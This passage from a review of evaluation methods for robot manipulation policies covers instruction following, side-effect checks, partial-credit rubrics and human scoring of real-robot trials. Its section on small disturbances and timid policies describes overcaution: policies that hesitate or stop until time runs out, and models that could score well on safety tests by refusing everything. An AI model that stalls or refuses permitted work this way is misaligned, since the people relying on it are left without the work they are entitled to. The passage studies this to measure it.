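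A model that is better at answering questions about images doesn't necessarily make a robot better at following instructions. Qwen3-VL correctly answered 19 of 20 questions about one of RoboFollow's scenes, while the vision-language part of π₀.₅ got 3 right. Yet a policy built on Qwen3-VL had an intent score of only 6.3% at L1 in that scene, compared with 75.7% for π₀.₅ trained on the same tasks. More varied training instructions helped somewhat. Using five wordings per task instead of one raised π₀.₅'s intent score at L3 from 41.5% to 53.0%.

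Guo and colleagues also ran a small test on a real robot, in which π₀.₅ succeeded in 20 of 40 trials with training instructions and 6 of 40 with new ones. The new instructions were for different tasks, some of which may have been harder. All the simulation results come from policies trained on RoboFollow's own recordings. The policies in the main results were trained on all 3,750 recordings, but those in the Qwen3-VL comparison and the test of varied wordings were trained on only 800, all from one scene. Guo and colleagues did not test training on more varied layouts, but they note that the makers of π₀.₇, a newer model, report better instruction following with more diverse data.

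### Counting the wrong tasks that a robot completes

In *MESA*, Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026) vary the scenes more than RoboFollow does. Every recording and every test has its own arrangement of objects, and each scene allows several tasks the policy was trained on. To check that the instruction is necessary, they gave π₀.₅ instructions drawn at random from the whole benchmark. The success rate dropped substantially, and the robot succeeded only when it happened to attempt the right task.

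MESA's success checks look for the other feasible tasks as well as the requested one. If S is the share of rollouts in which the robot completes the requested task and D the share in which it completes a different one, the language following rate is

L = S / (S + D).

A language following rate below 50% means the robot completed wrong tasks more often than right ones. On familiar single-arm tasks, π₀.₅ has a success rate of 62.8% and a language following rate of 87.6%, so it can follow instructions fairly well after training in scenes that require it. Its failure to switch objects in LIBERO-Object is probably due largely to the training data there. A buyer therefore can't judge from a policy's name alone how well a particular trained version will follow instructions.

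Kinds of objects that never appeared in the robot training data cause far more trouble. The table gives results for two-armed tasks. It includes an agent based on GPT-6.1-Sol, a general-purpose OpenAI language model that Wilcox and colleagues did not train on MESA data.

| Policy | Tasks | Success rate | Language following rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ | Familiar | 68.7% | 92.9% |
| π₀.₅ | New kinds of object | 18.6% | 28.7% |
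| GPT-6.1-Sol agent | Familiar | 41.2% | 73.2% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol agent | New kinds of object | 52.4% | 79.5% |

The agent is less skilful on familiar tasks, especially when it has to pass an object from one hand to the other, but new objects don't confuse it. It is far too slow for normal use, because the model typically computes for 13 times as long as the robot moves. Wilcox and colleagues ran it only 10 times per task, compared with 50 for the other policies.

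The wrong choices are often understandable. In the single-arm tasks, π₀.₅ tended to mistake peaches and tomatoes for apples, whereas a weaker policy without a pretrained language model picked up wrong objects more or less at random.

The language following rate leaves out rollouts in which the robot completes no task. Based on the figures in the table, π₀.₅ completed the requested task in about 19% of rollouts with new kinds of object, a wrong task in about 46%, and no task in about 35%. In that last group, the robot could have reached for the right object and dropped it in some rollouts and fumbled the wrong object in others. Distinguishing these cases would require a measure like RoboFollow's intent score.

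## Detecting side effects of a completed task

A side effect is a change the robot makes that was neither requested nor needed to complete the task, such as knocking over a mug on the way to a plate. The success checks in LIBERO and SimplerEnv mostly do not test for such changes.

Different kinds of side effects require different measurements. Comparing the scene before and after the rollout reveals displaced objects and some damage. Collisions and excessive force can leave everything in place, so detecting them requires a record of contacts during the rollout. To detect unrequested actions after the task is complete, evaluators must let the rollout continue past the first success.

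### A before-and-after check

Researchers have used a basic version of this check since at least 2021. *ManipulaTHOR* (2021), a benchmark for a simulated mobile robot with an arm, reported the usual success rate and a stricter one that excluded any rollout where the robot hit or moved another object. *Towards Disturbance-Free Visual Mobile Manipulation* (2021) used the same two scores but allowed disturbances of up to about 1 cm.

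For the kitchen counter, the check could work like this:

1. Let the scene settle, then record the position and tilt of every object except the bowl. Without the settling time, the robot could get the blame for objects that the simulator itself pushes apart.
2. Run the policy and record the same values at the end.
3. For each object, calculate the distance moved, d, and the change in tilt, θ. Count the object as disturbed if d > 2 cm or θ > 15°.
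4. Report successes with no disturbed objects separately from successes with at least one.

Here is one successful rollout with invented numbers.

| Object | Distance moved | Change in tilt | Disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate | 0.8 cm | 1° | No |
| Mug | 1.6 cm | 90° | Yes |
| Drawer | 0.3 cm | 0° | No |

The mug fell over almost on the spot, so a check of positions alone would have missed it.

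The next table, also invented, sorts 100 rollouts each from two policies.

| Result | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Success, nothing else disturbed | 84 | 60 |
| Success, something else disturbed | 6 | 30 |
| Failure, nothing else disturbed | 7 | 2 |
| Failure, something else disturbed | 3 | 8 |

Both policies have a success rate of 90%, but A completes the task cleanly in 84% of rollouts and B in only 60%.

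All four counts are worth publishing: successes with and without side effects, and failures with and without them. SafeLIBERO, a version of LIBERO with added obstacles, has separate rates for success and collision avoidance (*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, 2026). These rates don't show how often a success involved a collision. If readers knew only that policy B succeeded in 90 of 100 trials and disturbed something in 38, its clean successes could number anywhere from 52 to 62.

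The rate of unsafe successes also depends on whether it is calculated over successful episodes or all episodes. In *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 48% of episodes, and 12.5% of those successes were unsafe, which is 6% of all episodes. For ACT, a smaller policy without a language model, 37.5% of successes were unsafe.

### Tolerance, force and time

Published tolerances for how far a bystander object may move differ by a factor of four. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) flags any movement over 5 mm and reports violation rates of 7.5% to 15.0% for six VLAs on LIBERO-Spatial. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses 2 cm on LIBERO tasks and reports rates of 1.3% to 4.0% for versions of π₀.₅ and GR00T with working cameras. The policies and tasks differ somewhat, but the tolerance probably explains much of the gap. The right tolerance also depends on the scene, since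 a 5 mm shift matters more for a wine glass at the edge of a counter than for a mug in the middle. Reporting the rate at several tolerances avoids having to justify a single threshold.

A pose check misses harm that leaves no displacement, such as a crushed carton or a scratched cabinet. Force measurements can detect some of this harm. *SafeVLA-Bench* also flags contact forces above 200 N, roughly the weight of 20 kg. On LIBERO-Goal, four VLAs exceeded that limit in 15.0% to 23.0% of cases. Each did so more often than it moved a bystander object by 5 mm, so at least some of the high forces occurred without moving a bystander object that far. Some of these forces may have been part of the task, since LIBERO-Goal includes opening a drawer. A force limit is also an imprecise measure of damage, because an egg breaks at far less than 200 N.

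Comparing only the start and end states also would not reveal that the robot knocked over a mug and then righted it. Recording each object's largest displacement during the rollout would reveal it.

The evaluator also has to decide how long to watch the robot. *ManiSkill-HAB* (2024), a benchmark for tidying simulated homes, has a label called "dubious success" for a robot that opens something, returns to its resting position and then accidentally closes it. Another label covers a robot that completes the task and then collides with things too much. LIBERO stops too early to record either outcome. RoboFollow does give some credit to a robot that stops once the task is done.

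Watching the robot for a few seconds after it first succeeds would be enough to see whether the gripper withdraws without hitting anything. Watching for a minute is a fair test for a robot that runs unattended, but a harsh one if an operator would stop the robot once the task is done. Saving the poses both at the first success and at the end lets readers evaluate the robot at either point.

### Which changes were necessary

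If the mug is on the plate, the robot has to move the mug, and a baseline of "nothing moves" would count that as a side effect. The designers could exempt the mug in that scene, but they would have to write such exemptions by hand for every task.

A baseline from competent demonstrations accounts for this automatically. Suppose that in 20 such demonstrations, the plate slides up to 1.5 cm as the bowl lands and the mug never moves more than 2 mm. Reasonable limits might then be 2 cm for the plate and 5 mm for the mug.

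*RoboEval* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with eight simulated tasks for two-armed robots and more than 3,000 demonstrations by people steering the arms in virtual reality. It counts the robot's contacts with its surroundings, contacts between its own parts, and slips of the grasped object. In successful demonstrations, people averaged no contacts with the surroundings when lifting a pot or a tray, but 6.4 when turning a valve. A rule against all contact would therefore be reasonable for the pot but would fail most competent people on the valve.

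Contact counts depend partly on how long the rollout lasts. π₀.₅ averaged 12.4 contacts on the valve task, almost twice as many as people, but it took about 528 control steps, compared with 150 for people. People made more contacts per step, but the total is still more useful to the valve's owner.

Demonstrations also have drawbacks as a baseline. Limits taken from careless demonstrations will be too lax, and limits from one layout may not suit another. Some problems may also exist before the robot moves, so *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) splits the safety cost in VLA-Arena, a benchmark with 170 tasks, into the part already present in the starting scene and the part the policy added.

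*LIBERO-Recover* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts an unintended change as a failure only if the robot caused it, the goal is still unmet, and continuing as before would not reach the goal. It treats all other unintended changes as normal variation. For example, if a robot has to put a bowl on a plate, knocking a mug onto the plate first is a failure because the mug blocks the bowl, but smashing the mug on the floor is normal variation because the robot can still place the bowl.

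This definition suits the benchmark, which tests whether robots can recover from their own mistakes. It restarts policies from 2,178 situations that real policies got into in LIBERO. The hardest of its four levels covers changes to objects that aren't part of the task but now block it. The six policies tested rarely repaired these side effects, even though the task depended on it. Each recovered from at most 12.4% of these cases in any suite, and from none in the suite with the longest tasks. At the easiest level, where the robot only has to retry an action, the best result was 56.9%.

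### Similar success, different collisions

*RoboEval* contains several pairs of policies with similar success rates but very different contact counts. On the valve task, ACT succeeded in 36% of rollouts and a lightly fine-tuned version of π₀.₅ in 28%, a gap well within the margin of error. ACT averaged 10.5 contacts with its surroundings, while the π₀.₅ version averaged 19.8. Their rollouts were about equally long, so duration doesn't explain the difference in contacts.

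The choice of contact measure can reverse a comparison between policies. GR00T stacked two blocks successfully in 4% of rollouts, and Diffusion Policy, a smaller policy trained only for that task, did so in 6%. GR00T's arms hit each other or themselves 23.6 times per rollout, compared with 2.0 for Diffusion Policy. But Diffusion Policy hit its surroundings more often, 4.6 times per rollout compared with 2.6. Almost all of these rollouts failed, so the counts mainly reflect contact during failed attempts.

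A success rate of 0% doesn't distinguish a robot arm that does little harm from one that keeps pushing. Suh and colleagues either blacked out a robot's wrist camera or froze its image from the start of the rollout. A version of GR00T that received no readings of its own joints failed every time in both conditions. It never pressed on anything with more than 100 N for five consecutive steps when the image was black, but it did so in 33.3% of rollouts when the image was frozen.

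They also tested π₀.₅ on a real WidowX arm that had to put a block in a bowl. With the scene camera blacked out, it succeeded in nine of ten trials but touched something it shouldn't have in two of those nine. With working cameras, it succeeded in all ten without any such contact. The operators had to note these contacts themselves. Wagh and Rudrasamudram's *FRAME* includes collision measures in its evaluation software but omits them from its real-robot tests because they require contact or proximity sensors.

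### Stopping at the first violation

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends LIBERO's task files so that they can list safety constraints alongside the goal. A constraint can forbid contact between the robot and a bottle or between the bowl and the bottle, or limit how hard the gripper presses on a person's hand. The code checks the constraints at every step, and any violation ends the rollout as a failure.

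Sixty of the benchmark's 75 tasks involve physical safety, such as grasping objects by a suitable part or moving around clutter and simulated hands. The other 15 test whether a model refuses dangerous instructions. For training, Cui and colleagues generated 19,664 collision-free demonstrations with a motion planner and had people screen them.

After training on these demonstrations, π₀.₅ succeeded in 58.0% of rollouts with familiar stationary obstacles on the table and collided in 2.7%. When the researchers rearranged the objects, success hardly changed, at 56.3%, but collisions rose to 6.3%. In a separate comparison, training without obstacles was much less effective, with π₀.₅ succeeding in 18.7% of rollouts and colliding in 60.3%.

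A strict ban on collisions is reasonable here because the tasks can be done without them. On the tasks with unfamiliar hands and objects, the motion planner, which is given the location of everything, succeeded 87.0% of the time and never collided. π₀.₅ succeeded 51.3% of the time, with a collision rate of 10.0%.

If the rollout ends at the first violation, however, evaluators can't tell whether the robot would have finished the task, so they can't distinguish a skilled but careless policy from one that would have failed anyway. Recording the violation and letting the rollout continue would fill in all four rows of the table for policies A and B.

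### Smooth movements and an extra orange

RoboLab, a simulated benchmark of 120 tabletop tasks, logs each time the robot grasps the wrong object, drops something or hits something with its gripper, but these side effects don't change whether the task counts as a success (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, *RoboLab*, 2026). In an example from NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment*, a robot told to put all plastic bottles in the bin did so, but also added an orange, and was credited with a success. The pose check above would flag the orange. The main results table in *RoboLab* has no column for the logged events, so it doesn't show how common such successes are.

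That table does report how smoothly the robot moved. The measure, SPARC, breaks the gripper's speed over time into frequencies and calculates the length of the resulting curve. Jerky motion contains more frequencies, which makes the curve longer and the score more negative. GR00T N1.6 was the smoothest of five policies at −6.87 but succeeded in only 7.2% of rollouts, while π₀.₅ scored −8.34 and succeeded in 28.0%.

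Smoothness is useful to know but a poor substitute for measuring side effects, because an arm can move smoothly while knocking a mug off the counter. In *RoboEval*, policies moved with less jerk than people in 26 of 48 comparisons, although people had almost no slips or self-collisions.

### Small disturbances and timid policies

People often don't care if a plate slides a centimetre. Reporting side effects separately allows for this, because the ordinary success rate still counts those rollouts as full successes. People do seem to mind some collisions, though. In an example from *Trustworthy Evaluation of Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a jerky robot that hit the bin but got the rubbish in received a quality grade of 2 out of 10, while a slow, deliberate attempt that dropped the rubbish outside the bin received a 4.

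A more serious objection is that penalties can reward robots for doing nothing. Suppose a benchmark gives one point per success and subtracts three for each rollout with a disturbance. Policy B, with 90 successes and 38 rollouts with disturbances, would score 90 − 3 × 38 = −24, while an arm that never moved would score 0. Reporting the success and disturbance rates separately would show that the motionless arm disturbed nothing but also never completed the task.

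It also reveals milder cases of excessive caution. In the *LIBERO-Safety* test with familiar obstacles, about 39% of π₀.₅'s rollouts failed without a collision. Cui and colleagues found that robots in such failures often stopped too cautiously or hesitated until time ran out, though some went for the wrong object. In the tasks about dangerous instructions, they included harmless ones too, so that a model couldn't do well by refusing everything.

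Even when success and side effects are reported separately, someone choosing between policies has to decide how much the side effects matter. A policy with 90% success and 60% clean success may be better than one with 75% and 72% if the counter holds plastic cups, and worse if it holds crystal. Counting disturbed objects doesn't help with that decision, because a nudged saucer and a smashed glass each count once. Developers who train a policy by reinforcement learning have to make the same decision, since they must combine success and side effects into one reward.

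An overly cautious policy can score well if a paper reports only the share of successes without side effects. A policy that stops whenever a mug is near a plate will succeed only in easy scenes, where there is little to knock over. Comparing policies on the starting scenes where both completed the task removes most of that advantage.

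## Giving partial credit with rubrics and progress scores

When only success is counted, a robot that drops the bowl just beside the plate gets the same score as one that never moves. This loses the most information on hard tasks, where almost every rollout fails. In *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 30 tasks on real robots, none of the five policies tested ever stacked five paper cups and put them on a shelf, but their progress scores on that task ranged from 8.5 to 54.5 out of 100.

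A progress score measures how far a rollout got through the task. RoboArena, a network of laboratories that test policies on real robots, collects a score from 0 to 100 for each rollout. Many other evaluations use a rubric, which lists the stages of a task and the points for each.

### Splitting a task into stages

Each stage should be defined so that two people watching the same video would agree on whether the robot completed it. *BridgeWAM* (2026) gives one point for each of four stages in putting a computer mouse on its pad: lifting the mouse, keeping hold of it on the way, placing it within the pad, and setting it down without dropping it.

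The evaluator also has to decide whether later stages count after an earlier one fails. In *SiMDex* (2026), a robot that fails one stage of a drill task gets zero for the stages after it, because it can't reach them. In a task with four objects, the robot can fail on one and still try the next, so each object counts independently.

The score also depends on the number of stages. If the stages for the bowl are grasping, carrying and placing, a robot that only lifts the bowl has completed one of three and scores 33%. If they are approaching, touching, gripping, lifting, carrying and placing, the same robot has completed four of six and scores 67%.

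Someone who chooses the stages after watching the rollouts can, even unintentionally, pick ones that suit a favourite policy. *FlowDPG* (2026) therefore fixed its criteria before anyone scored a rollout. It also grades the quality of each stage on up to three points, so a secure grasp earns more than one that needed adjusting.

### From stages to a score

Let y_k be 1 if the robot reached stage k and 0 if it didn't. With weights w_k that add up to 100, a weighted score is

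P = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + w_n y_n.

When n stages are weighted equally, each has a weight of 100/n. A furthest-milestone score gives each stage a cumulative value and takes the highest value reached. A deduction score starts at 100 and subtracts points for each fault.

These methods can give quite different results for the same behaviour. Suppose a robot misses the bowl once, then grasps it, carries it to the plate and drops it beside the plate. The point values below are invented.

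| Method | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equal stages | A third each for grasping, carrying and placing | 67 |
| Weighted milestones | 50 for grasping, 20 for carrying, 30 for placing | 70 |
| Furthest milestone | 20 after grasping, 60 after carrying, 100 after placing | 60 |
| Deductions | Minus 10 if the bowl isn't on the plate, minus 5 per missed grasp | 85 |
| Separate target score | Record the chosen object and the success separately | Right object, failure |

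Papers differ in how they award partial credit. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives each stage equal credit, so a robot that completes four of the six steps in a bowl-stacking task scores 0.67. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) uses weights. Pushing an object away, for example, earns three points for contact, three for manipulating the object and four for completing the task. The paper defines success separately. In *TF²-Steering* (2026), a robot closing a zipper receives the highest score it reaches, which is 0.2 once the left hand lifts the bag, 0.6 once the right hand starts pulling and 1.0 once the zipper is closed.

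A weighted score can penalise a robot for completing the task in an unexpected way. If the robot pushes the bowl onto the plate without grasping it, the weighted rubric in the table gives it only the 30 points for placing, while the furthest-milestone rubric gives it 100.

Rubrics that deduct points from 100 tend to be generous, because the deductions for all the possible faults may add up to much less than 100. In *Entangle* (2026), a robot that has to wring a towel loses 10 points for each twist direction it omits. If there are two directions, a robot that folds the towel but never wrings it keeps 80 points. Under a separate rule, a robot that makes no progress scores zero.

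*PLanAR* (2026) subtracts unnecessary actions:

score = (N_done − N_extra) / N − 0.1p.

N is the number of actions the robot executed, N_done the number that match the required sequence, and N_extra the number that were redundant. The penalty p is 1 if the robot's own check of the final state was wrong. Taken literally, the formula gives a score of at least 0.9 to a robot that performs one correct action and stops, because N doesn't include the required actions the robot left out.

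In simulation, a progress score can use distance instead of stages. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) measures how much closer the target object is to its goal at the end than at the start, so a bowl that began 30 cm from the plate and ended 5 cm away has made 25 cm of progress. It measures the movement of other objects separately.

A rubric can also combine milestones with deductions. *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (Yadav, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) scores whiteboard wiping by the furthest milestone reached, with one deduction.

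| Furthest milestone | Score |
|---|---|
| Picks up the eraser | 0.2 |
| Approaches the whiteboard | 0.4 |
| Sets the eraser on the board while still holding it | 0.6 |
| Makes the wiping motion | 0.8 |
| Erases at least 90% of the text | 1.0 |
| Flips the eraser along the way | −0.1 |

A robot that flips the eraser and wipes without removing any text scores 0.7. One that erases 85% of the text scores 0.8, and so does one that wipes with the eraser the right way round but removes none.

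### How RoboChallenge counts retries

Each rollout in RoboChallenge is worth up to ten points, and each policy gets ten rollouts per task, so a task score is out of 100. Some stages are critical, meaning that the rollout fails without them. This is the example that Yakefu and colleagues give for opening a drawer:

| Stage | Points | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| The arm reaches the drawer | 2 | Yes |
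| The gripper turns towards the handle | 3 | Yes |
| The drawer is open | 4 | Yes |
| The arm returns to its starting position | 1 | No |

Each retry subtracts half a point. The rollout ends early if a stage's score becomes negative or if the robot fails more than four retries in a row.

These rules allow a success to score lower than a failure. A robot that needs four retries at each critical stage, opens the drawer, but doesn't return to its starting position earns 0 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 points. A robot that reaches the handle perfectly but never opens the drawer earns 5. Yakefu and colleagues intend this because they want the score to describe both how cleanly the robot worked and whether it finished.

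In the actual drawer results, the policies π₀ and CogACT each had a success rate of 0% and a score of exactly 50. Ten rollouts that each reached the handle but never opened the drawer would produce that score. Knowing this is useful to a developer, but someone who wanted the drawer opened would still find it closed after every attempt.

### When success and progress disagree

Progress scores can reverse the ranking of two policies by success rate. Suppose the bowl task has three equal stages and each policy gets ten rollouts. Policy A completes five and makes no progress in the other five. Policy B completes three and, in the other seven, carries the bowl to the plate but fails to place it.

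| Policy | Grasped | Carried | Placed (success) | Progress score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50 |
| B | 100% | 100% | 30% | 77 |

B's progress score is (3 × 100 + 7 × 66.7) / 10, or about 77. If a near miss is worth c points instead of 66.7, B scores 30 + 0.7c, which is higher than A's 50 only when c is more than about 29. A rubric that reserves 80 points for the final placement would put A ahead.

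Someone who needs bowls on plates should choose A. A developer might prefer B, because all its failures occur at one step and fixing that step could raise its success rate to 100%.

Such reversals also happen in practice. On RoboChallenge's task of sorting three books onto a shelf, a version of π₀.₅ trained for that task never succeeded but scored 60. A version of π₀ trained on many tasks succeeded once in ten attempts but scored 26.5. A single success is weak evidence that the second policy is better. Wu and colleagues ran far more trials, testing policies on 100 tasks with 15 trials per task on each type of robot. On the AgileX robot, π₀.₅ had a higher success rate than one version of their own policy (17.2% against 15.5%) but a lower progress score (34.8% against 36.3%). The gaps are small, so the choice of measure could easily decide which policy ranks first.

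### Full marks only for success

*A Diagnostic Benchmark for Embodied Mind, Physical Action, and Mind-Action Composition* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents Mind2Act World, a benchmark of 30 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, whose scoring avoids one of these problems. A rollout gets 100 points if and only if it succeeds. A failed rollout gets partial credit under its task's rules, or zero. In a meal-assembly task, for example, the robot earns credit for each requested item that it releases into the correct tray and that stays there. Repeating an action earns more credit only if it meets a new requirement, and the robot gets no credit for declaring that it has finished.

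No failure can therefore outscore a success, but a policy that succeeds less often can still have the higher average score. X-VLA succeeded in 626 of 9,000 episodes and π₀.₅ in 574, yet π₀.₅ averages about 8.5 against X-VLA's 8.0 when the benchmark's three groups of tasks are weighted equally. Huang and colleagues' overall score gives half the weight to the group with the most complex tasks, where π₀.₅ did better, which widens its lead to 7.6 against 6.2.

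Partial credit also doesn't help if even the first stage is too hard. On four of the tasks, all nine systems tested had an average score of zero.

### Credit for the wrong object

Small differences in a rubric's wording can determine whether a robot gets credit for doing the wrong task. Yadav and colleagues give a point for picking up the spoon when the task is to put a spoon in a dish rack. But for "put the black sponge in the blue bowl", they give one point if the robot "picks up object" and two if it "puts object in correct location". Other instructions for the same scene involve a watermelon, a red bottle and a roll of tape, so there were probably other objects to pick up. The rubric doesn't require the object to be the sponge, though the evaluators may well have understood it that way.

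A safer version would be:

- One point if the robot lifts the black sponge clear of the table.
- Two points if the black sponge is in the blue bowl and the robot has let go of it.
- No more than one point if the robot has put anything else in the blue bowl.
- A separate note, worth no points, of which object the robot lifted first.

The table compares a literal reading of the original with the new version.

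| What the robot does | Original | New | First object lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the sponge in the blue bowl | 2 | 2 | Sponge |
| Lifts the sponge and drops it | 1 | 1 | Sponge |
| Puts the sponge in the purple bowl | 1 | 1 | Sponge |
| Lifts the watermelon and drops it | 1 | 0 | Watermelon |
| Puts the watermelon in the blue bowl | 2 | 0 | Watermelon |

A rubric can describe a different task from the instruction. In *WAM-TTT* (2026), the printed instruction for a task called "Swap Place" is to pass one object from the left hand to the right and put it down somewhere, but the rubric gives points for making two objects trade places. Presumably the instruction, the rubric, or both are wrong.

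### Scoring the choice of target separately

The note about the first object can become its own score, much as RoboFollow separates intent from execution. Physical Intelligence, which developed the π₀.₅ model, did this in *π0.5* (2025). The paper's language following rate is the share of trials in which the robot selected the correct object, and its task success rate is the share in which the robot also put the object in the right place. The testers put the target farther away than the other objects, so a policy that ignored the instruction should select it only about 20% of the time. π₀.₅ followed instructions much more often than π₀.

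Physical Intelligence's test and MESA use the same name for a measure, but MESA's counts only completed tasks. A robot that picks up the right object and then drops it would raise the rate in Physical Intelligence's test and leave MESA's unchanged.

VLABench, a simulated benchmark, uses a looser test of intention. *Eq.Bot* (2025) explains that a rollout gets an intention score of 1 if the gripper comes within 15 cm of the target at any time, and 0 otherwise. A robot told to pick up a bowl would therefore score 1 even if it went straight for a mug 10 cm from the bowl. A low score across rollouts is more informative, because it means the robot rarely went near the target. VLABench also has a progress score for partly completed tasks. *Learning to Use Imagination* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports both scores alongside the success rate.

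*ManipScope* (Li and colleagues) gives partial credit for wrong choices by scoring each requested property separately. If the instruction asks for a small red object and the robot chooses a large red one, it gets credit for the colour but not for the size or the exact target. This suggests which word the policy missed, although a single correct choice could still be luck. *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026) is stricter in its language-following tests, counting a trial as a success only if the robot handles the correct target.

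### Arbitrary weights

Nobody has a principled way to decide how much of a task is done once the robot has grasped the object. The *HoloBrain-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives grasping very different weights in different tasks. A policy that always grasped the objects and never placed any would score 50% on placing a cup, 40% on placing shoes and 20% on a task where two items have to go into tight slots, even if its grasping skill were the same in all three.

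Huang and colleagues therefore compare scores between systems on the same task but not between tasks. Averages over several tasks still depend on how each task's steps are weighted, so a policy can gain a few points just by being good at one heavily weighted step.

Comparing scores across benchmarks is even less meaningful. On RoboChallenge, the π₀.₅ versions trained for single tasks had an average success rate of 43.7% and an average score of 62.2, so their failed rollouts must have earned at least 33 points on average. In Mind2Act World, π₀.₅'s failures earned about 2 points. The difference is probably due to harder tasks and stricter partial credit, but the scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

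### Half-finished work that makes things worse

A progress score is higher for a half-finished task than for one the robot never started. This is reasonable when a bowl ends up closer to the plate, but some tasks are worse half done than not started. The HoloBrain rubric for putting objects in a cabinet gives 0.2 for unlocking it and 0.15 for opening it, so a robot that leaves the cabinet unlocked and open with nothing put away scores 0.35. In the swapping task, a robot scores 0.8 when the second object is in the first one's place but the first is still in temporary storage.

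Some rubrics give full marks for a bad result. In one of Yadav and colleagues' tasks, a robot told to put a plate on the table gets the maximum score even if it drops the plate onto the table.

*UMI-Bench 1.0* (2026) usually awards points for the final stable state of the scene, so a robot loses the credit for putting a bag into a container if the bag springs out again. This keeps robots from earning points for work they later undo, but it wouldn't help with the cabinet, which is still unlocked and open at the end. A rubric for the cabinet could withhold the points for unlocking and opening it until the robot has locked it again. Evaluators could also record whether the owner would prefer the scene as it was at the start.

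A rubric can also take off points for collisions. In Eq.Bot's real-robot tests, a robot that reaches the requested arrangement but hits another object gets 0.8, and the trial counts as a failure. Under this rule, a collision at least lowers the success rate.

### A success rate for every stage

*Score the Steps, Not Just the Goal* (ElMallah, Chhajer and Lee, 2025) argues that papers should report how often the robot completed each stage. The proposed tool, StepEval, would record a 0 or 1 for each stage of a rollout and count the rollout as a success only if every stage scored 1.

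They illustrate the argument with a pancake-flipping robot from earlier work by Kress-Gazit and colleagues. One policy picked up its spatulas and flipped the pancake every time but completed the whole task in only 17% of trials, because it usually failed to get the pancake onto the plate. With three equally weighted stages, its progress score would be (100 + 100 + 17) / 3, or about 72. The policy looks incompetent by its success rate and fairly good by its progress score, but neither number shows that plating is the problem.

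Stage rates also make the choice of weights less important. If r_k is the share of rollouts that completed stage k, the average weighted score is

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_n r_n,

so readers who dislike a paper's weights can apply their own. They can't do this if the paper reports only the final score.

When a task's stages have a fixed order, dividing each stage's success rate by the previous stage's, as with CALVIN's chains, shows where a policy fails. In the bowl example, policy A succeeded every time it grasped the bowl, so it needs to get better at grasping, while policy B needs to get better at placing.

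The rates also allow a simple check for errors. If every stage is necessary, the overall success rate can't be higher than the rate for any single stage. ElMallah and colleagues break this rule in their sample report, where an imaginary method succeeds 95% of the time overall but only 80% of the time at the final placement.

Zhu and colleagues used stage records to compare a policy with and without access to its own predictions of future camera images in 500 real-robot trials. Without the predictions, a larger share of failures happened while the robot was searching for or approaching an object. With them, failures were more often in stages that involved contact, such as grasping. The predictions therefore seemed to help mainly before the robot touched anything, which an overall success rate couldn't have shown.

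The main drawback is the extra labelling, since a task with six stages needs six judgments per rollout instead of one. StepEval would have a vision-language model make those judgments, but ElMallah and colleagues present only a design for the tool and don't report how accurate it would be. The video may not show whether water went into a bowl, and then neither a model nor a person could label that stage reliably.

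## Judging real-robot trials with people and with automated judges

With a physical robot, a person or a trained model has to decide whether each trial succeeded. A person usually also sets out the objects, starts the policy and decides when to stop it, and how each of these jobs is done can change the score.

### Rules for human evaluators

In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe how three of them watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink. The robot emptied the cup, hesitated above the table for a few seconds, and then tipped the cup over while putting it down. Two called this a failure and the third called it a success. They recommend writing the criteria down before the first trial, in enough detail to settle such cases. Here, the criteria would require the robot to pick up the cup, pour all the ice into the sink and put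 the cup back without tipping it over. The person who designed the behaviour should write the criteria and someone else should apply them, which makes gaps in the wording easier to notice.

The starting scene can affect the result more than the choice of policy. In a test of shirt folding, two policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of trials. Both always succeeded from three of the five starting positions and mostly failed from a fourth. A tester who used the easy positions for one policy and the hard ones for the other would have found a large difference that didn't exist. Reusing the same positions also helps testers notice changes in the room. After the lab was reorganised, a policy that had succeeded in 13 of 20 trials from four of these positions failed all eight new trials.

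Yakefu and colleagues compared three kinds of tester on two RoboChallenge tasks: the people who had recorded the training data, newcomers who had only read the instruction, and the policies' own developers. The developers got better results because they noticed where the policy tended to succeed and kept putting the box there. The newcomers' results were the least stable. RoboChallenge now overlays a reference photograph on the live camera image, and the tester moves the objects until the two match. Yakefu and colleagues found that this gave more stable results than relying on experienced testers.

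Evaluators also need a rule for when a trial ends. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), a test of seven policies on low-cost arms, had no standard time limit, so the operators decided when to stop, which determined how many retries the robot got. Evaluators need a separate rule for trials that someone interrupts for safety or because the hardware breaks. Counting every interruption as a failure penalises a policy for faults such as a worn-out motor, while discarding them all inflates the success rate of a policy that often crashes into things.

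Hiding which policy is running prevents several kinds of bias. In *Mulligan* (2026), the operator sets out the objects and runs every policy from that placement under an anonymous label. The labels change with each new placement, and the operator learns which policy was which only after the session, so they can't arrange the objects to suit a favourite or judge it more leniently. Running the policies in turn also spreads any change in lighting across all of them. Evaluators in *RoboArena* (2025) don't know which policies they are comparing either.

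In *RoboLineage* (2026), two annotators using the same rubric agreed on 97.0% of outcomes, but on only 91.0% of the stages at which the main failure happened. Even with written rules, a few percent of human labels may therefore be wrong or debatable, which limits how precisely anyone can measure an automated judge's accuracy.

### How AutoEval runs trials without a person

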